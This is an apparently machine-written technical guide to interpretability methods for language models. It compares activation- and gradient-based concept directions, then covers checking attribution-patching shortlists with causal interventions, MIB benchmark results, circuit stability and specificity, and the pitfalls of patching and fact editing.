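Drechsel and Herbold compared activations and gradients by building directions for the same concepts from each. Their study covers 15 tasks, including gender, religion and indirect object identification, in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

For each example, they paired the real next word with an alternative, such as "she" with "he". They recorded one of three signals for each word: the activations, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, or the gradient with respect to the weights. They then turned the differences between the pairs into a direction in two ways. One was to average them:

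d = (1/N) Σ oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the signal for the real word, Aᵢ is the signal for the alternative, and oᵢ is 1 or −1, chosen so that all the differences point towards the same concept. The other way to combine the signals was to train a small network that compresses each signal to a single number and uses that number to predict the difference. Three signals and two ways of combining them gave six methods, which Drechsel and Herbold also compared with sparse autoencoder features.

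The detection score is a direction's worst result across several tests, such as separating the concept from neutral text and from competing concepts, so a good result on one test can't offset a bad result on another. The intervention score is the average of how much adding the direction raises the probability of the target word and how much subtracting it lowers that probability. The researchers limited the strength of each intervention so that a score for general language modelling stayed within 1% of its original value.

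Average differences in activations worked best for detection, while average differences in weight gradients worked best for intervention. For steering, it is most useful to compare activations with activation gradients, because both produce a direction to add to the residual stream. Activation gradients had about twice the effect of activations but were worse at detection. Their steering advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of choosing the best scope for each task.

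The trained network usually made detection worse. With gradients, it generally did not improve intervention either, so averaging was simpler and better. Sparse autoencoder features had the weakest intervention effects of all the methods.

Part of the gradient methods' advantage may come from the token position they learned from. They used the position before the pronoun, where an intervention has to act to affect the model's prediction. The activation methods had to use the pronoun itself, because activations just before it are the same whichever candidate word follows. Choosing sparse autoencoder features at the earlier position raised their average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, but this was still far below the gradient methods' scores, so position doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

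The test also favours gradients because the gradient methods use the slope of the loss for a particular next word, and the intervention score measures the probability of that same word. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that the results don't show what happens over longer passages. A large effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since a gradient can point along a direction that real activations never take.

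### Detection, steering and combinations

For detection, the best starting point is a probe or a difference between average activations, computed at a single well-chosen layer. In Drechsel and Herbold's study, a single layer did better on the validation data than all layers together in 93% of cases. A trained probe is preferable to a difference between averages when accuracy matters most and there are enough labels, provided it passes a control task that tests for the likely shortcuts.

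Averaged activation gradients are a better choice for steering the model toward or away from a particular next word. Weight gradients suit permanent edits to the model. For steering longer text, the difference between average activations is a strong alternative that takes little compute, and Shafran and Geva's results give no clear reason to expect a restricted probe to beat it.

Combining the methods makes sense when a system has to recognise a concept and then act on it. The simplest way is to detect the concept with an activation-based direction and intervene with a separate gradient-based one. Drechsel and Herbold also trained a network that reads activations and outputs a change to the weights. It generally outperformed their other trained networks but did not consistently beat simple averages. If one direction has to both detect and intervene, restricting a probe to sensitive directions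 keeps most of its accuracy.

Combining the two methods also helps when a probe has found a property and the researcher wants to know whether the model uses it on a given prompt. The slope of M along the probe's direction can be misleading. In the example with two noisy copies of z, this slope is only 0.04, although the model uses the property. A better estimate is ∇M·δ, where δ is the average activation with the property minus the average without it. In that example, δ is (1, 1) and the estimate is 1, which equals the average change in M when z goes from 0 to 1.

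## Checking a shortlist with causal interventions

A gradient-based ranking predicts the effect of changing each component, and activation patching can test those predictions. Patching only the highest-ranked components would reveal false positives but not important components that the gradients missed. A proper check also includes patching a sample of low-ranked components, patching the whole shortlist together, and testing on prompts that were not used to produce the ranking.

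### The procedure and its budget

Suppose a researcher has used attribution patching to rank a model's attention heads and wants to check the top 50. One procedure is:

1. Before computing any gradients, divide the prompt pairs into a search set and a held-out set.
2. Rank the heads on the search set, with the same metric and replacement activations that the patching experiments will use.
3. Patch each of the top 50 heads separately, then do the same for 100 heads drawn at random from the rest.
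4. Compare each measured effect with its prediction.
5. Patch the whole shortlist at once, then do the same with random sets of 50 heads.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the held-out pairs without changing the shortlist.

With 100 prompt pairs, the single patches take (50 + 100) × 100 = 15,000 patched forward passes. Patching every head in a model with 1,024 heads would take 102,400 passes. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so patching all of them takes 14,400 passes and sampling is unnecessary.

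The joint tests add little compute. Patching the shortlist as a group takes 100 passes, and patching 20 random sets takes another 2,000. Repeating everything on 100 held-out pairs brings the total to 34,200 passes. A researcher with less compute can run the patches on the held-out pairs alone, because they give the fairer test. Some heads reach the top 50 partly by chance on the search prompts, and their effects tend to shrink on new prompts.

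It is best to compare predictions with measurements separately for the shortlist and the random sample. Suppose every head in the shortlist has a real effect near 1, in an order unrelated to the predicted one, and every head in the sample has an effect near 0. The correlation across all 150 heads would be high, although the ranking within the shortlist would be worthless.

The random sample can show that misses are rare but cannot rule them out. If none of the 100 sampled heads matters, as many as 27 of the other 874 could still be important, at 95% confidence. Misses are more likely among heads just below the cut-off and those with a high reliability score, which is Zhang and Wang's warning sign for curvature. Any spare passes are therefore best used on these heads.

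### Testing the shortlist as a group

Single patches can't show how components work together. To second order, the effect of patching several components at once is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for each pair:

Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to components i and j. A shortlist of 50 heads has 1,225 pairs, so patching every pair on 100 prompts would take 122,500 passes. Patching all 50 heads together takes 100 passes and includes every interaction, though it doesn't show which heads interact.

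If the effects of removing each shortlisted component separately add up to 2.0, but removing them all together has an effect of 3.5, some of them probably compensate for one another, so removing one alone does little. A joint effect of 1.2 suggests that several heads pass on the same signal in sequence, so the sum counts the same influence on the output more than once.

Patching all the shortlisted heads together tests whether the model needs them, while patching everything else tests whether those heads are enough on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the second test for confirming a circuit, with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For the earlier search, they prefer prompts that differ in only one respect.

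Patching any 50 heads will do some damage, so the result needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with a random set that contains the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP layers. It finds circuits on 1,000 examples, tests them on 200 others, and defines

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

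If accuracy is 90% originally, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Matching the component types matters because an MLP layer contributes much more to the output than a single head. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set might include an essential component.

The held-out prompts should also be more varied than the search prompts. Sun divided addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. The rankings of connections fell into about five clusters, including one for problems where the first number was longer and another for problems where the second was longer. A shortlist from one cluster could pass a test on new problems of the same kind but fail on problems from the other clusters.

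### Agreement differs between models

Good agreement between attribution patching and activation patching in one model is weak evidence that they will agree in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared these methods in two robot-control models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. The researchers altered the robots' written instructions in five ways, such as replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched the attention outputs of selected layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

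| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.49) | 0.097 (p = 0.45) |

The p-value for π0.5 implies about 60 comparisons. If they were independent, the true Pearson correlation could be as high as about 0.33, which is still far below the value for GR00T N1.7.

The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. For four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but barely changed the Pearson correlation, so they don't explain the whole failure.

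The study can't identify the cause of the failure in π0.5. That model's movement generator shares its attention layers with the rest of the model, while GR00T N1.7 uses separate layers to bring in the instruction, but the two models also differ in other ways. Testing only GR00T N1.7 would have given a researcher no reason to expect the failure. Here the remedy is to patch every layer of the movement generator, which takes little compute because each model's generator has few layers.

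### MIB and the current ranking of methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides common tests for methods that find circuits, and a separate set for methods that locate variables inside activations. The circuit tests cover 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

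For each method, MIB keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces all the others with their activations from the source run. It then measures faithfulness, which is 0 when every component is replaced and 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. The main score is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the faithfulness curve for circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model.

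*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reran the main methods on these tests and added a new method, MAttr. The table gives the average CPR on the validation prompts, with attention heads and MLP layers as the units. The averages for activation patching come from the 12 individual scores.

| Method | Average CPR | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, base activations into the source run | 0.28 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
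| Gradient times patch shift | 0.46 | 100–1,000 backward |
| RelP | 0.72 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500–5,000 backward |
| Activation patching, source activations into the base run | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| GIM | 1.31 | 100–1,000 backward |
| DBM, a learned mask | 1.48 | 3,000 backward |
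| MAttr, a learned mask | 2.06 | 500 backward |

A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model. Gradient times patch shift did no better on IOI in three of the four models. The ranking of MLP layers seems to be the cause, since the weak gradient methods ranked those layers differently from MAttr but ranked attention heads similarly. If a ranking places one essential MLP layer near the bottom, its circuits will fail at almost every size.

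The gradient methods also ranked differently here than earlier work suggested. GIM scored almost twice as high as RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported as the best attribution method on MIB.

Activation patching measures each component's effect exactly, but it scored below GIM and ten-step integrated gradients. Its score also depended heavily on the direction of the patch. Restoring one component in the source run often has no effect, because the components it works with still carry the wrong information. Patching is therefore the right way to test a prediction about a single component's effect, but ranking components by those effects is not the best way to assemble a circuit.

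MAttr learns its ranking with many components patched at once. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size and gives every component a weight between 0 and 1, higher for components with higher scores. It then blends each component's activation with the source-run value according to that weight and uses the gradient to raise the scores of components that help preserve the original answer. After one step of basic gradient descent, the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients. With the learning turned off, MAttr scored 1.33, about the same as GIM, so most of its advantage comes from updating the scores as the other components change.

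The gap is larger when the units are connections. In September 2026, MAttr led the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A CPR that high means the circuit favours the correct answer far more than the full model does, because the ranking leaves out components that reduce the logit difference. If the logit difference is 3.6 in the full model and −3.6 with every component replaced, a faithfulness of 5.6 means a logit difference of about 37. Because such a circuit is not an accurate copy of the model, MIB's second measure, which scores circuits on how closely they match the full model, is better suited to explaining what the model normally does.

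Arora and colleagues also criticize CPR for giving half its weight to circuits that contain more than half the model, and only about a tenth to those that contain less than 10%. They propose a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits and counts only whether the circuit prefers the right answer. On this measure, the gap between MAttr and integrated gradients almost disappears for heads and MLP layers, at 0.48 against 0.47. The large lead in CPR is therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small shortlist.

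According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two simpler improvements worked particularly well in an earlier competition on MIB: combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

### How stable a shortlist is

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, even when measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the average effect as a statistical estimate with its own uncertainty. To separate real variation from gradient error, they computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI. By their count, this takes two forward passes per connection, or about 65,000 per prompt. The exact scores varied widely between prompts from the same task, and EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradients to score connections, added further noise.

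Small differences in the averages can then change the circuit. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. If the heads on either side of the cut-off have averages of 0.30 and 0.28, another set of 100 prompts could easily reverse their order.

Méloux and colleagues measured this by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each one. They tested IOI, subject–verb agreement and predicting a later year, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard index. For example, two shortlists of 50 heads with 40 in common would have an index of 40/60 = 0.67.

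The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change the researchers tried, including new samples, reworded prompts and different settings. No method, including EAP-IG, which averages over several gradients, gave consistently stable circuits. Averaging along the path reduces the error from curvature, but a head's importance can still vary between prompts.

Bootstrapping a finished shortlist takes no extra model runs. The researcher saves each head's estimated effect on each prompt, resamples the saved numbers, and counts how often each head stays in the top 50. A head that appears in 98% of the resampled shortlists is a much safer finding than one that appears in 55%. A head with a stable average effect may still matter on only some of the prompts, so the spread across prompts is worth reporting too.

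### Whether a shortlist is specific to its task

A shortlist can be stable and beat a random set because its components matter for everything the model does. To test for this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on that task and on five others. The tasks ranged from addition to science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples.

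| Units and method | Share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits all had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP layers and three of them heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, a behavior unrelated to any particular task.

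Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. The researchers removed units by setting their activations to zero, which can do general damage, but they reached the same conclusions when they replaced the activations with their means.

In one exception, intervening on the components that appeared only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A random control would not have distinguished this circuit from the others. Running the joint test on at least one unrelated task takes few extra passes and shows whether a shortlist is specific to the task.

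### What an intervention can miss

Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly, but only for the replacement activation and patching direction the researcher chose. The MIB scores show how much the direction can matter.

A patch can also put the model in a state that no normal text would produce. In the IOI example, if we patch only one duplicate-token head, it signals that "Mary" appears twice while the other duplicate-token heads still signal "John", so later layers receive contradictory information. Mean activations can be even less natural. For example, if an activation is always either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), its mean is (0, 0), which never occurs. Heimersheim and Nanda say that swapping activations between similar prompts usually disturbs the model less than zeroing or averaging them, but doesn't remove the problem.

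Later components can also compensate for a patch, an effect called self-repair. For example, when a name-mover head in GPT-2 small stops working, backup heads start copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, so the head would still show up in the results but look less than a third as important as it is.

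Self-repair can explain some disagreements between gradients and patching. If the backup heads respond only to a large loss, a small change won't activate them, and the gradient will predict a fall of 2.0. This overstates the effect of removing the head, although it correctly measures what the head contributes when the model runs normally. To check whether self-repair caused the disagreement, the researcher can repeat the patch with all later components held at their base-run values. If the fall is 2.0 in that test and 0.6 in the ordinary one, later components restored 1.4.

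A successful patch can hide earlier steps as well. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the base run contains random words, restoring the neuron's activation produces "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not. A researcher who tested only in this direction would find the neuron and miss the head, whereas patching random-word activations into the normal run reveals both.

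### Finding a fact and editing it

Even a well-confirmed location may be the wrong place to edit a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal localization is a poor guide to where to edit a fact. They could change a fact by editing layers other than those where patching had located it.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even when patching that layer has no effect. Suppose layer 5 detects "Colosseum", and layer 10 uses its output to add 4 to the logit of "Rome". Layer 15 does nothing on this prompt, so patching it has no effect. If layer 15 were edited to add 10 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the residual stream contains "Colosseum", the model would answer "Paris". A successful edit needs only a layer that can detect the subject and change the output, whereas patching identifies the layers that produce the current answer.

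The location with the largest effect may even be a bad place to edit. If other computations also use layer 5's output, editing it could change the model's answers about the Colosseum's age or the language spoken nearby. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* warns that editing a weight matrix may affect other behaviours if many tasks rely on it. It also cites separate evidence from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) that editing methods can have low specificity, meaning they also change outputs they were supposed to leave alone. Anyone who wants to edit a fact should try several layers, including some with small patching effects, and check that the new answer holds when the question is reworded and that answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

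### What to report

A published shortlist should come with:

- the metric, the units, the two kinds of prompt, the replacement activations and the direction of the patch
- the scoring method, and whether it ranks components by signed or absolute effect
- the number of top-ranked and low-ranked components patched, and how the researcher chose the low-ranked ones
- the agreement between predicted and measured effects in this model, separately for the two groups
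- the joint effect on held-out prompts, next to the sum of the single effects and the results for random sets of the same size and type
- how often each component stays on the shortlist when the prompts are resampled
- the effect of the same intervention on an unrelated task
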